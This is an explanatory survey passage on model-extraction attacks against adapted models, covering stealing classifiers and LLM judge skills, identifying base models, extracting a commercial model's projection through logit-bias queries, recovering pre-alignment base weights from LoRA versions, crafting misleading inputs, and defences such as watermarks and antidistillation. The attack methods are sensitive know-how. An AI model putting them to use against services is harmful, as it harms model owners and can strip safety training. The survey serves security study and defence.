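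Agreement between the copy and its victim was usually only a little higher than the copy's accuracy. It was 94.9% on SST-2 and 82.2% on MNLI. For comparison, Krishna and colleagues also trained five SQuAD victims on the same data with different random starting points. On real questions, those five agreed with one another at 90.4 F1, while the copy agreed with its victim at 86.6. The copy answered questions well, but it resembled its victim less than a model retrained on the original data would have.

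### Why the base model makes copying cheap

In the SST-2 experiment, the attacker had to learn from the victim only what fine-tuning had added, because the copy's ability to process English was already in the base model. That ability can't have come from the victim's answers. Each answer of "positive" or "negative" carries at most one bit of information, so 67,349 of them carry at most about 8 kilobytes, while large BERT's roughly 340 million weights would fill more than a gigabyte.

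Krishna and colleagues tested how much the attacker's pretraining matters by using QANet, a question-answering network with 1.3 million randomly initialized weights, whose only pretrained component was a set of word vectors. QANet scored 79.5 when trained on real SQuAD questions with the victim's answers, so it could learn the task, but 58.9 when trained on Wikipedia queries. That is a drop of about 21 points, compared with only 4.5 for BERT. Without the word vectors, QANet scored 54.0 when trained on Wikipedia queries and 43.2 when trained on random words.

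Starting the copy from a pretrained model also helps with image models. In *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack*, Ahamed, Roy and colleagues (2025) copied a small CIFAR-10 classifier that was 80.2% accurate. A copy that started from random weights reached 60.0% accuracy after 5,000 queries and 73.7% after 25,000, even though the queries were real images from the same dataset. Copies that started from pretrained models did notably better, especially with few queries.

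The attacker's base doesn't have to be the same as the victim's. Krishna and colleagues tried several pairings on SQuAD, all with Wikipedia queries.

| Victim's base | Attacker's base | Copy's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Large BERT | XLNet | 89.2 |
| Large BERT | Large BERT | 86.1 |
| Small BERT | Large BERT | 84.2 |
| Small BERT | Small BERT | 83.0 |
| Large BERT | Small BERT | 81.2 |

XLNet, a newer and stronger model, made the best copy despite the mismatch. But a match also seems to help. When the attacker used small BERT, copying the small victim worked better than copying the large one, although the large one is normally the better model. If an attacker doesn't know which model the hospital started from, picking the strongest base available looks sensible.

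### Copying a LoRA model with generated pictures

*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) updated the attack for image classifiers adapted with LoRA. The victim models were copies of ViT-Base, pretrained on ImageNet-21k and adapted with rank r = 4 to recognise birds, everyday objects, indoor scenes, food or flowers. The attacker knows the class names, which a service normally has to reveal, and generates pictures of those classes.

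1. A chatbot turns each class name into varied descriptions, specifying the subject, background, angle, lighting and style. An image generator draws a picture from each description.
2. The attacker trains a first copy on ten pictures per class, using the class name in the description as a provisional label (a pseudo-label). This takes no queries.
3. The attacker generates more pictures and runs them through the copy. If the copy predicts the intended class with at least 95% confidence, the attacker keeps the provisional label. From the rest, the attacker sends the victim the pictures about which the copy is least confident.
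4. The attacker trains the copy on both groups, then repeats steps 3 and 4 until the query budget runs out.

Some labels will be wrong, because the generator may draw a raven when asked for a crow. The attack therefore refines each label q during training by mixing in the copy's own prediction p:

q_new = μ · q_old + (1 − μ) · p

Suppose μ is 0.9, the label is 100% crow, and the copy predicts 60% crow and 40% raven. The new label is 96% crow and 4% raven. If the copy keeps making similar predictions, the label keeps moving toward raven.

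Wang and colleagues compared this selective method with a simpler version that sends every generated picture to the victim, without selection or refinement. Both had 10,000 queries. The table gives accuracy on real test photographs, with the simpler version first.

| Victim's task | Victim | Copy from the same base | Copy from a different base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.1% | 75.4%, 73.2% | 45.7%, 50.1% |
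| Everyday objects | 94.5% | 87.6%, 89.3% | 51.8%, 65.0% |
| Indoor scenes | 85.5% | 82.4%, 82.6% | 59.2%, 65.1% |
| Food | 91.1% | 79.0%, 80.6% | 43.2%, 44.5% |
| Flowers | 98.7% | 93.7%, 87.5% | 59.3%, 61.2% |

The paper's "attack success rate" is the copy's accuracy divided by the victim's. The highest rate, 96.6%, was for indoor scenes when the copy and the victim had the same base model. The abstract says the attack reaches this rate even when the base models differ, but the highest rate in that case was 76.1%.

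With the same base model, the generated pictures helped but weren't essential. An older attack that queries the victim with ordinary web photographs reached 71.0% on birds and 82.5% on food, where it beat both versions of StolenLoRA. With the different base model, the older attack's result on birds fell to 6.8%.

The two bases differed in quality as well as identity, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that hiding the base model's identity would protect the hospital. The second base had the same architecture, but its developers had pretrained it on fewer images and without labels. A weaker base would make any copy worse. In Krishna and colleagues' test, a different but stronger base improved the copy. An attacker who guessed wrong but chose a base as good as the victim's might therefore lose much less than the table shows.

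The success rate also overstates what the attacker learned from the victim, because part of the copy's accuracy comes from the image generator. A picture generated from the word "sunflower" has a fairly reliable label before the attacker queries the victim.

Hiding the probabilities mattered more here than it did for BERT. With the same base, the simple version's accuracy on birds fell from 75.4% to 67.0% when only labels were available. The likely reason is that, with 200 kinds of bird, the probabilities show which species the victim treats as similar, whereas in a two-way choice they add little to the label. With the different base, the effect was inconsistent, and some copies improved slightly.

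Wang and colleagues propose a defence in which the owner trains two LoRA adapters, A and B, and chooses one at random to answer each query. The training loss is

L = L_A + L_B − λ · KL(A ‖ B)

L_A and L_B measure the two adapters' errors on the task. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much their output probabilities differ, so subtracting it trains the adapters to differ. Both can still usually give the right answer, but an attacker who collects the answers gets a mixture from two models.

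With the same base, the defence cut the web-photograph attack's accuracy on birds from 70.9% to 20.8%. The simple version of StolenLoRA lost 23 points, but the selective version lost only 9.6. It relies less on the victim because it keeps many of its own labels and corrects others as it goes. An attacker who noticed the inconsistency could also send the same picture several times to see both adapters' answers, though this would use up queries.

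### Copying a skill from a language model

Free text is harder to copy than a label, and it's harder to tell whether the copying has worked. Success is easier to check for some specialised skills that produce a score or a choice, such as judging other models' answers, which developers use to test and train chatbots. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeStealer*, copied this skill from several large models prompted to act as judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

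A judge can score one answer from 1 to 10, pick the better of two, or rank several. The attacker asks only for scores and derives the comparisons and rankings from them. For example, if three answers to a question score 8, 5 and 5, the first beats the other two, which tie. Three queries therefore give the attacker three scores, three comparisons and a ranking. This method is fairly reliable: comparisons derived from the victims' scores matched their direct comparisons 88.7% of the time on average.

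The attacker also favors questions that differ from earlier ones, on which the copy's predictions are uncertain, or on which the copy shows a bias, such as giving higher scores to answers padded with empty words. Training gives the copy some credit for near misses, so a 7 counts as closer to an 8 than a 2 does.

The main tests used 600 queries, covering 200 questions with three answers each. The copies were Qwen3 models fine-tuned with LoRA. The table shows how often the copies agreed with GPT-5.4 on one set of questions.

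| Size of copy (parameters) | Exact score | Within one point | Better of two answers | Ranking of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 30.0% | 49.6% | 80.4% | 52.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 59.1% | 76.9% | 61.1% |
| 8 billion | 45.4% | 68.6% | 88.5% | 71.4% |
| 32 billion | 49.8% | 72.8% | 90.4% | 77.7% |

The largest copy usually picks the same answer as the original judge when comparing two, but gives a different score half the time. Some of this disagreement may be unavoidable because a judge's output can vary with prompt wording and random sampling.

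The attack also worked on UniRRM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge answers. A 1.7-billion-parameter copy picked the same winner as UniRRM in 83.6% of comparisons.

Sun and colleagues compared their method with other ways of copying. In one of these, which used 600 randomly chosen queries split among all three kinds of judgement, the 1.7-billion-parameter copy agreed with GPT-5.4 on 56.3% of comparisons, so their method made a real difference. But these results don't show how much the copy learned from GPT-5.4 and how much Qwen could already judge without it. A good answer is often obviously better than a bad one, and a 32-billion-parameter model would pick it without help.

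*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) tested the copying of medical, financial and legal knowledge by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on GPT-4.1's answers to 500 queries. The attack built new questions around the terms in earlier answers, favouring those that the copy predicted least well. Without any defence, the copy agreed with GPT-4.1 on 62.3% and 50.2% of the questions in two medical tests, 28.4% and 37.8% in two financial tests, and 41.5% in a legal test. With 1,000 medical queries, agreement reached 68.5%. The paper defines the attacker's gain as the improvement over the Llama model before this training, which is the right measure. However, its main results don't subtract that model's agreement with GPT-4.1, so they don't show how much the attack added.

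Comparing a copy with the model it was trained from can change the conclusion about whether the copying worked. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, copied Meditron-7B, a language model adapted for medicine. They sent it 48,000 medical questions and used 25,000 of the answers to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with LoRA, for about $12. They describe the copy as highly faithful. But on BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts word by word, the copy's answers scored 0.416 for similarity to Meditron's, while the original Llama 3's scored 0.495. On a second measure of meaning, the copy scored slightly higher than the original, at 0.348 compared with 0.320. By these measures, fine-tuning brought Llama 3 little or no closer to Meditron.

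An attacker could therefore plausibly copy a narrow skill with a few hundred or a few thousand queries, and the judging results are the best evidence for this here. However, the price of an attack is a poor indicator of its success, and an agreement figure is hard to interpret without the base model's own score for comparison.

### What a copy leaves out

A copy learns from the victim's answers to certain inputs, so it can differ from the victim on others. Krishna and colleagues' SQuAD copies learned a general ability to find answers but few of their victim's particular responses to meaningless queries. When tested on new queries of the same meaningless kinds used to train them, the copies agreed with the victim at only 59.2 F1 for Wikipedia queries and 50.5 for random words. Five separately trained victims agreed with each other only slightly less on such queries (53.0 and 41.2).

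Wang and colleagues found a similar limit with images, even under ideal conditions. Starting from a different base, they trained a copy on the victim's own training photographs. The copy's predictions were close to the victim's on test photographs from the same task but less close on general web photographs. On unfamiliar inputs, each model's predictions depend more on its own base. A copy of the hospital's model might handle chest infections just as the original does but respond quite differently to a veterinary report.

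A copy may also fail to refuse requests that the victim model would refuse. Jahan and Sun trained their copy of Meditron only on answers to ordinary medical questions, and it refused harmful requests far less often than Meditron did. If the attacker never records a refusal, the copy has no examples of when to refuse.

For the same reason, the copy can reveal only what the recorded answers conveyed about the hospital's patients. If the hospital's model memorised a patient's name but never produced it in response to the attacker's queries, searching the copy won't find it. Wang and Luan point out that attackers can also use a copy to design inputs that mislead the victim model. Such an input will work only if both models share the weakness it exploits, which is more likely when they started from the same base model.

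## What can an attacker do once the base model is known?

Most of the attacks described so far work better if the attacker knows which base model was used, and some don't work at all otherwise. The hospital may have published the model's name. If not, the attacker can test a list of candidates, because most organisations adapt a popular public model rather than pretrain their own.

### Identifying the base of an image classifier

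Chen, Shen and colleagues identified the base model of image classifiers that returned only a label, using pairs of images that one candidate base model represents similarly (*Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, 2021).

1. Take an ordinary photograph x. Starting from a blank image, adjust the pixels until the candidate base gives the new image x′ almost the same internal features as x. To a person, x′ may look like noise.
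2. Send both images to the target and note whether they get the same label.
3. Repeat this with other photographs and the other candidates, then choose the candidate with the largest share of matching pairs.

If the target's developer froze the candidate's layers and trained new ones on top, the new layers receive nearly the same features for images x and x′ and will usually give them the same label. If the target has a different base, the two images' features will usually differ.

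The researchers tested 126 classifiers built on seven public bases with frozen layers. The attack found the right base for 95.2% of the classifiers with 10 pairs per candidate (140 queries in total), and for all of them with 50 pairs per candidate (700 queries).

Pairs can also match by accident. A handwritten-digit classifier may assign the same digit to most pictures that look nothing like digits, and in one such case a wrong candidate matched on 86% of its pairs. Chen and colleagues therefore tried ignoring matches on the most common label and naming a base only if at least seven matches remained. Every base the attack named under this rule was correct. Without the rule, the attack wrongly named a candidate for 5 of 18 classifiers whose real base was not on the list, and for 5 of 36 that had no pretrained base.

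Fine-tuning the base's own layers generally made identification less reliable. The attack also had trouble distinguishing a clean base from a tampered version of it, and was right for only 34 of 54 classifiers in that test. A hospital could not rely on the attack to check whether a supplier used a tampered base.

Identifying the base model also helped with copying. When the researchers trained copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers on labels from the victim models, copies built on the right base did better than the others with 10,000 or more queries.

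### Identifying the base of a language model

An attacker can change a pixel slightly but not a word, so *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) used existing exam questions. Good models mostly give the same correct answers, so correct answers are poor evidence of a model's origin. The same unusual wrong answer from two models is better evidence, just as a teacher suspects copying when two pupils make the same odd mistake.

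For each candidate base, the researchers searched 3,000 multiple-choice questions for 40 that the candidate answers wrongly. They chose questions on which the candidate is confident, gives the same answer whatever the order of the options, and answers differently from an unrelated model. They then asked the suspect model each question with the options in four different orders and counted how many of the 160 answers matched the candidate's. The test requires the candidate's token probabilities, but only text output from the suspect.

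In a test on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the method found 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%, with an AUC of 0.967. Changes to the suspect model's system prompt or sampling settings did little to reduce the method's performance.

An older method, from *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), relies on the tendency of a fine-tuned model's outputs to stay close to its parent's. When Zhang and colleagues sent plain text to every model, the older method had a slightly higher AUC than theirs (0.988 against 0.965). When they used each model's recommended format, which wraps questions to a chat model in a template, its AUC was only 0.556. The second comparison is more realistic because chatbot users normally can't remove the template.

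A high score points to a family of models rather than a specific one, because the test counted any two members of a family as related. It might not distinguish Llama 3 from Med-Llama-3, for example. An attacker who checks 200 unrelated candidates at a false-positive rate of 1% should expect about two false matches. The tests didn't include developers who try to hide a model's origin, perhaps by training it to answer the public questions differently. A hospital model that returns only diagnosis codes can't answer exam questions, so the test wouldn't work on it.

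### Solving for the last layer

If the hospital trained only a new head on a known base, an attacker may be able to calculate that head exactly. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, did this with classifiers built on BERT. The frozen part of such a model, the encoder, turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, its features y. The head multiplies the features by a set of weights a for each class, adds a bias b and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. For any class i and class 1,

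log pᵢ − log p₁ = (aᵢ − a₁) · y + (bᵢ − b₁)

The service returns the probabilities, and the attacker computes y with the public encoder. That leaves 768 weight differences and one bias difference unknown, so 769 queries with independent features are enough to find them all. Each query gives an equation for every class, so more classes don't require more queries.

Suppose there are only two features, and the classes are pneumonia and heart failure. Three notes have features (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the left side of the equation comes to 1.5, 3.5 and −0.5. From the first note to the second, only the first feature changes, rising by 1. The left side rises by 2, so the first weight is 2. From the first note to the third, only the second feature changes, rising by 2. The left side falls by 2, so the second weight is −1. The first note then gives a bias of 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5.

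The attacker learns only the differences between classes, because adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the same reason, a copy with the right differences gives the same answers as the original.

The table gives the results for a 12-layer BERT on SST-2 (film reviews) and MNLI (pairs of sentences).

| Task | Encoder | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Copy's agreement with victim |
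|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Frozen | 769 | 75% | 100% |
| SST-2 | Fine-tuned | 1,821 | 91% | 83% |
| MNLI | Frozen | 1,536 | 43% | 100% |
| MNLI | Fine-tuned | 3,456 | 83% | 44% |

Ordinary sentences worked as queries, so a service would have trouble recognising the attack. However, the models that the researchers copied perfectly were inaccurate ones that few developers would sell, such as a three-way classifier that was right 43% of the time.

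Fine-tuning the encoder defeats the calculation because the victim's features no longer match those the attacker computes, so the equations contain the wrong values of y. Agreement fell steadily as the learning rate for fine-tuning the encoder increased.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tried to fix this by first training a copy on the victim's answers. They then used the copy's encoder to estimate the features and solved for the head again, which required no extra queries. With 39,270 queries, this raised agreement on MNLI from 65.4% to 69.4% for DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Most gains were smaller, and with only 1,024 or 1,536 queries the extra step usually made the copy worse. So once the encoder has changed, most of a copy's quality comes from ordinary training on the victim's answers.

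### Measuring a hidden language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used similar algebra on commercial models without knowing their weights or size. A language model's last layer multiplies h internal features by a matrix W, the final projection, to score each of l possible tokens. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the number of features. Llama's first 7-billion-parameter model, for example, has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 features.

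The number h, called the hidden width, therefore limits how much the lists of scores can vary. If h were 2, every list would be a weighted sum of the same two lists, however many tokens the model had. The attacker collects more than h lists from different prompts and finds h by counting the independent directions among them.

OpenAI's service didn't return full lists. It gave log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it also let users add a bias to chosen tokens' scores. The researchers added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which lifted them into the top five alongside the usual favourite, R. For each lifted token i,

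zᵢ − z_R = log pᵢ − log p_R − B

where z is the original score. If B is 20 and the reported log-probabilities are −2 for the token and −14 for the favourite, the token's original score was 8 below the favourite's. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives the full list of scores, up to a constant.

The same lists also reveal W, but only up to an unknown h × h matrix G, because a model with projection WG and features G⁻¹y produces exactly the same scores as one with W and y.

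| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of finding the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all the widths were correct. At its request, the researchers didn't publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models, and they didn't extract those models' projections.

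OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested forbidding requests that combine biases with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing log-probabilities isn't enough if users can still set biases, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until it becomes the model's first choice, then work out the token's score from the bias required.

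The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. Knowing an adapted model's width could still shorten the list of possible base models. If fine-tuning left the projection unchanged, the attacker could check whether a public model's projection spans the same directions as WG. A match would be strong evidence that the two models share a base.

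### Recovering a base model from its LoRA versions

Some companies keep their base model private and publish only adapted versions. If they made several of these with LoRA, an attacker can work out the base. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, start from the fact that each version of a weight matrix is the same base matrix W plus a low-rank change:

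W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ

An attacker can't recover the original matrix from one adapted version, because there are endless ways to split that version into original weights and a LoRA change. Several versions narrow down the possibilities. As a simple example, suppose three developers each change a different row of the same three-row matrix. Every original row survives in two of the three versions, so the attacker can restore the matrix by majority vote. Real LoRA changes spread over the whole matrix, so the attack needs a more general method.

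1. Guess that W is the average of all the versions.
2. Subtract the guess from each version, and find the matrix of rank r that best fits what remains. This is the estimate of Mᵢ.
3. Subtract each Mᵢ from its version, and average the results to get a better guess of W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

The attacker can also estimate the LoRA ranks. Subtracting one version from another cancels W and leaves Mᵢ − Mⱼ, whose rank is at most the sum of the two LoRA ranks. Comparing many pairs gives enough constraints to find each rank, and this worked in every combination the researchers tried. The subtraction also reveals a version made from a different base, because the difference then has full rank.

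Using five LoRA versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion from a public sharing site, the researchers recovered the base model's weights with a typical squared error of about 10⁻¹⁸ per weight, compared with 10⁻⁷ from a single version. The recovered model produced almost the same images as the original. For Mistral-7B, they used 12 versions trained on example conversations and 8 trained further on human preferences. The result for the preference-trained versions means that an attacker could undo safety training and recover the model as it was before that training.

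The base models in these tests were public, so Horwitz and colleagues could check their results. At the time, they knew of no developer that had released several LoRA-aligned versions of a secret base model. They also knew of no defence against the method, though it doesn't cover full fine-tuning.

If a hospital group published five departmental models adapted from one private base, an outsider might recover that base and subtract its weights from those of each model. The outsider could then use attacks that compare an adapted model with its base, including those that infer training data from weight differences. The outsider could also attack the base directly for its pretraining data.

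### Inputs that mislead the adapted model

An attacker who knows the base can also design inputs that make the adapted model give wrong answers. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with image classifiers. The layers that a developer trains receive only the output of the frozen layers. If the attacker alters a photograph of one person until its features at the last frozen layer match those of another person's photograph, the classifier will name the second person, whatever its later layers have learned.

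In practice the match is only approximate, because the change has to be too small for people to notice. Let T_K(x) be the base's features for image x at layer K. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖T_K(x′) − T_K(x_target)‖, subject to d(x′, x) < P

where d measures the visible difference from the original and P is the largest difference allowed. All the work happens on the attacker's own computer, and the adapted model receives only the finished image. The table shows how often the attack produced the wrong answer the attacker wanted, or any wrong answer.

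| Task | Frozen layers | Intended wrong answer | Any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Flowers | None of 50 | 1.1% | 37.3% |

The attack was much weaker when the developer had trained more layers. The tasks, networks and values of P also differed, so the number of frozen layers may not explain the whole pattern. In a cleaner comparison, using a classifier of ants and bees, the attack succeeded 88.0% of the time with the base frozen and 87.4% with every layer fine-tuned. The researchers had fine-tuned the second version only briefly and at a low learning rate, so its weights had barely changed. A model seems to be better protected the further its features have moved from the base's, and unfreezing the layers doesn't guarantee that they move far.

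Training more layers can also make a model worse. The face recogniser was 98.6% accurate with only its last layer trained and 75.9% accurate after full fine-tuning, because it had just 90 photographs of each person. A hospital with little data may therefore have good reason to train only the last layer, even though this makes the model more vulnerable.

Wang and colleagues also tried retraining the whole model with an added penalty for features that resemble the base model's. For faces, this reduced how often the attack produced the attacker's intended wrong answer from 92.6% to 30.9%, but the attack still caused some wrong answer 91.5% of the time. Retraining also lowered the model's accuracy to 95.7%.

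The attacker doesn't need to know which classes the adapted model uses. *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes an attack that uses only the feature extractor and lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier by more than 40%.

### Inputs built on a stolen copy

If fine-tuning has changed the features too much, the attacker can train a copy on the victim's answers and use it to design the inputs. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested this on text classifiers fine-tuned from BERT. They used the copy's gradients to find the words that most affected its answer, added typos to those words, and sent the altered text to the victim.

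On news topics, the victim misclassified 47.5% of the altered texts when the attacker had made as many queries as the victim had training examples, and 53.6% with five times as many. With the best of three older attacks, which don't use gradients, the rates were 25.6% and 35.3%. On blog posts, the new attack reached 76.5%. These figures may include some ordinary mistakes, because the news classifier was wrong on 5.5% of unaltered texts and a classifier of customer reviews on 14.5%.

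Returning only labels, without probabilities, lowered the success rate of misleading inputs on news from 47.5% to 33.0%. The copy's accuracy fell only from 90.5% to 90.0%, so hiding the probabilities protected more against misleading inputs than against copying.

The choice of base model had a similar effect. He et al. paired victim models and copies made from large and small versions of BERT, again on news topics.

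| Victim's base | Copy's base | Copy's accuracy | Altered texts that misled the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large BERT | Large BERT | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| Large BERT | Small BERT | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| Small BERT | Small BERT | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| Small BERT | Large BERT | 90.7% | 37.2% |

All four copies were about equally accurate, but misleading inputs worked better against each victim when they were made with the copy that shared its base model. An attacker who wants to exploit the hospital model's mistakes therefore has good reason to find out which base model it uses.

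## What protects an adapted model against copying?

The owner of an adapted model can reveal less in each answer, block customers whose queries look suspicious, make the answers poor training material, or plant evidence that would later identify a copy. Hiding the probabilities is the easiest step, but it barely hindered the copying of BERT classifiers with two or three classes, though it gave more protection to a classifier of 200 kinds of bird. Limiting the number of queries doesn't help much if the skill being copied is narrow. Attackers needed only 600 queries to imitate GPT-5.4's choices as a judge, and an ordinary customer could easily send that many.

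### Detecting strange queries

Krishna and colleagues copied BERT models by sending them nonsense queries, and also tested whether a service could recognise such queries. They trained a classifier on the victim model's scores and internal features to distinguish the model's own training and validation examples from the attacker's Wikipedia queries. A service could then give random answers to suspected queries, and the attacker would learn nothing from those answers.

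In tests with equal numbers of real and fake queries, the classifier was right 99.3% of the time on MNLI and 98.8% on SQuAD. It also worked on kinds of nonsense queries it hadn't been trained on. Its lowest accuracy was 87.4%, on a test that included real MNLI examples with their words shuffled.

However, the real queries came from the same tidy datasets as the victim model's training examples. A hospital's clinicians might type hurried fragments that look as odd as an attacker's queries. An attacker can also avoid detection by sending real text, such as published case reports. Krishna and colleagues therefore consider the defence usable only where realistic queries are hard to collect, and add that an attacker could design nonsense queries to evade the classifier.

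Another experiment used a victim trained to recognise questions that have no answer. It returned "no answer" for 97.2% of the random-word questions and 78.6% of the Wikipedia ones. On real questions that do have answers, the copy trained with random-word queries scored 26.6 F1 and the one trained with Wikipedia queries scored 67.6, compared with 82.1 for the victim. However, an attacker can discard most of the "no answer" responses, and about one Wikipedia query in five would still return something useful.

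### Planting wrong answers

A watermark can't prevent copying but may prove it afterwards. In the version Krishna and colleagues tested, the service gives wrong answers to a randomly chosen 0.1% of queries and records those queries and answers. A model trained on the service's answers tends to memorise the wrong ones. The owner can later send the same queries to a suspected copy and count how many of the wrong answers it repeats.

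On MNLI, the watermark altered the answers to 0.1% of the attacker's queries, or about 393. A copy trained for three epochs repeated 52.8% of the altered answers, and one trained for ten epochs repeated 87.2%. A copy trained on unaltered answers matched only 2.8%. The watermark hardly affected the copy's accuracy, which was 77.3% after three epochs, compared with 77.8% without it.

A model that never trained on the service's answers might still match some planted answers by accident, since separately trained models often disagree about meaningless text. But the service picks each planted answer at random from two wrong labels, so such a model should match no more than about half of them, even if it disagreed with the victim model every time. Matching 87.2% of 393 planted answers would be strong evidence of copying.

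An attacker who expects a watermark can evade it in several ways. The owner has to query the copy to find the watermark, so the attacker can keep the copy private. The attacker can also return random answers to the exact queries used in training, fine-tune the copy again on different queries, or train it with differential privacy. Krishna and colleagues conclude that watermarking fails against informed attackers, but they didn't measure how well these methods work or how much accuracy the attacker would lose by using them.

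Honest customers also receive the deliberately wrong answers. One error in a thousand may be tolerable for film reviews, but a hospital could hardly accept a wrong diagnosis for one patient in a thousand.

Proof of copying may also be of limited use in court. *How to catch a distilled model*, a 2026 forum post, notes that no law specifically prohibited distillation at the time of writing. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, so a customer who did so would be breaking a contract.

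### Altering the answers

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the reasoning trace, is valuable training material because it shows how to reach the answer. A defence called antidistillation sampling changes the trace so that a model trained on it performs worse.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models on traces written by a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They altered the traces at three strengths, which reduced the larger model's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Immediately after training, the copies trained on altered traces performed worse than one trained on ordinary traces.

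The researchers trained the copies further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem many times and training makes the correct attempts more likely. At the two lower strengths, the gap almost disappeared. These copies also did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the altered traces still helped the attacker. The strongest alteration did lasting damage, but mainly because the larger model had become a very bad teacher. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% loss of quality would probably be too much for a commercial service.

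A copy that performs poorly can still be a good starting point for reinforcement learning. Suppose training on the traces raises a model's chance of solving a hard problem from zero to 2%. The model still fails nearly every time on a single attempt, but in 64 attempts it has about a 73% chance of at least one success, which reinforcement learning can build on. Earlier tests of such defences stopped before reinforcement learning, which can make a defence look more effective than it is.

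### Showing only a summary

Commercial services commonly hide the full trace and show customers a summary. Javaheri and colleagues tried to get around this by giving the summary and the final answer to a weak, freely available model, which wrote a plausible full trace. The new trace had to be as useful for training as the hidden one, but it didn't have to match it.

The researchers first tested the method on open models so that they could compare the reconstructed traces with the real ones. After reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved about as much from the reconstructed traces as from the originals. They also report that the method transferred reasoning ability from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. But they had too little computing power to combine distillation and reinforcement learning on models above 3 billion parameters, so the results may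 not hold for the models that a serious competitor would train.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw more benefit from hiding the trace in its own tests. On coding and defensive security tasks, models trained on exact traces did better than models trained on high-level summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. The level of detail may explain why this disagrees with the test on open models, where Javaheri and colleagues' summaries described every step and included the key results, and the attacker expanded them before training. OpenAI also used only light reinforcement learning. A vaguer summary probably gives more protection, but it also tells the customer less.

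O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning because customers pay for those tokens and need them to supervise AI agents. The first sign that an agent is going wrong often appears in its reasoning, so someone who can't see it may notice the problem only after the agent has done damage.

### The 2026 campaigns

The largest reported cases of copying involve general-purpose chatbots, which are pretrained and then adapted. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

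| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, use of software tools |

The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, so a per-account limit would have to be strict to matter. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. It linked the accounts to the three companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies.

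These are Anthropic's own figures, based on records that outsiders can't inspect. They measure how much the companies queried Claude, which doesn't show how much the companies' own models improved. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Javaheri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's researchers had rebutted similar accusations in 2025.

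In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint cybersecurity advisory of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it obtained this way.

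The advisory must be wrong to list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, because OpenAI and Anthropic released them in August and September 2025. This error is a reason for caution about the advisory's lists of models, but it doesn't disprove the main accusation. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should establish how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models.

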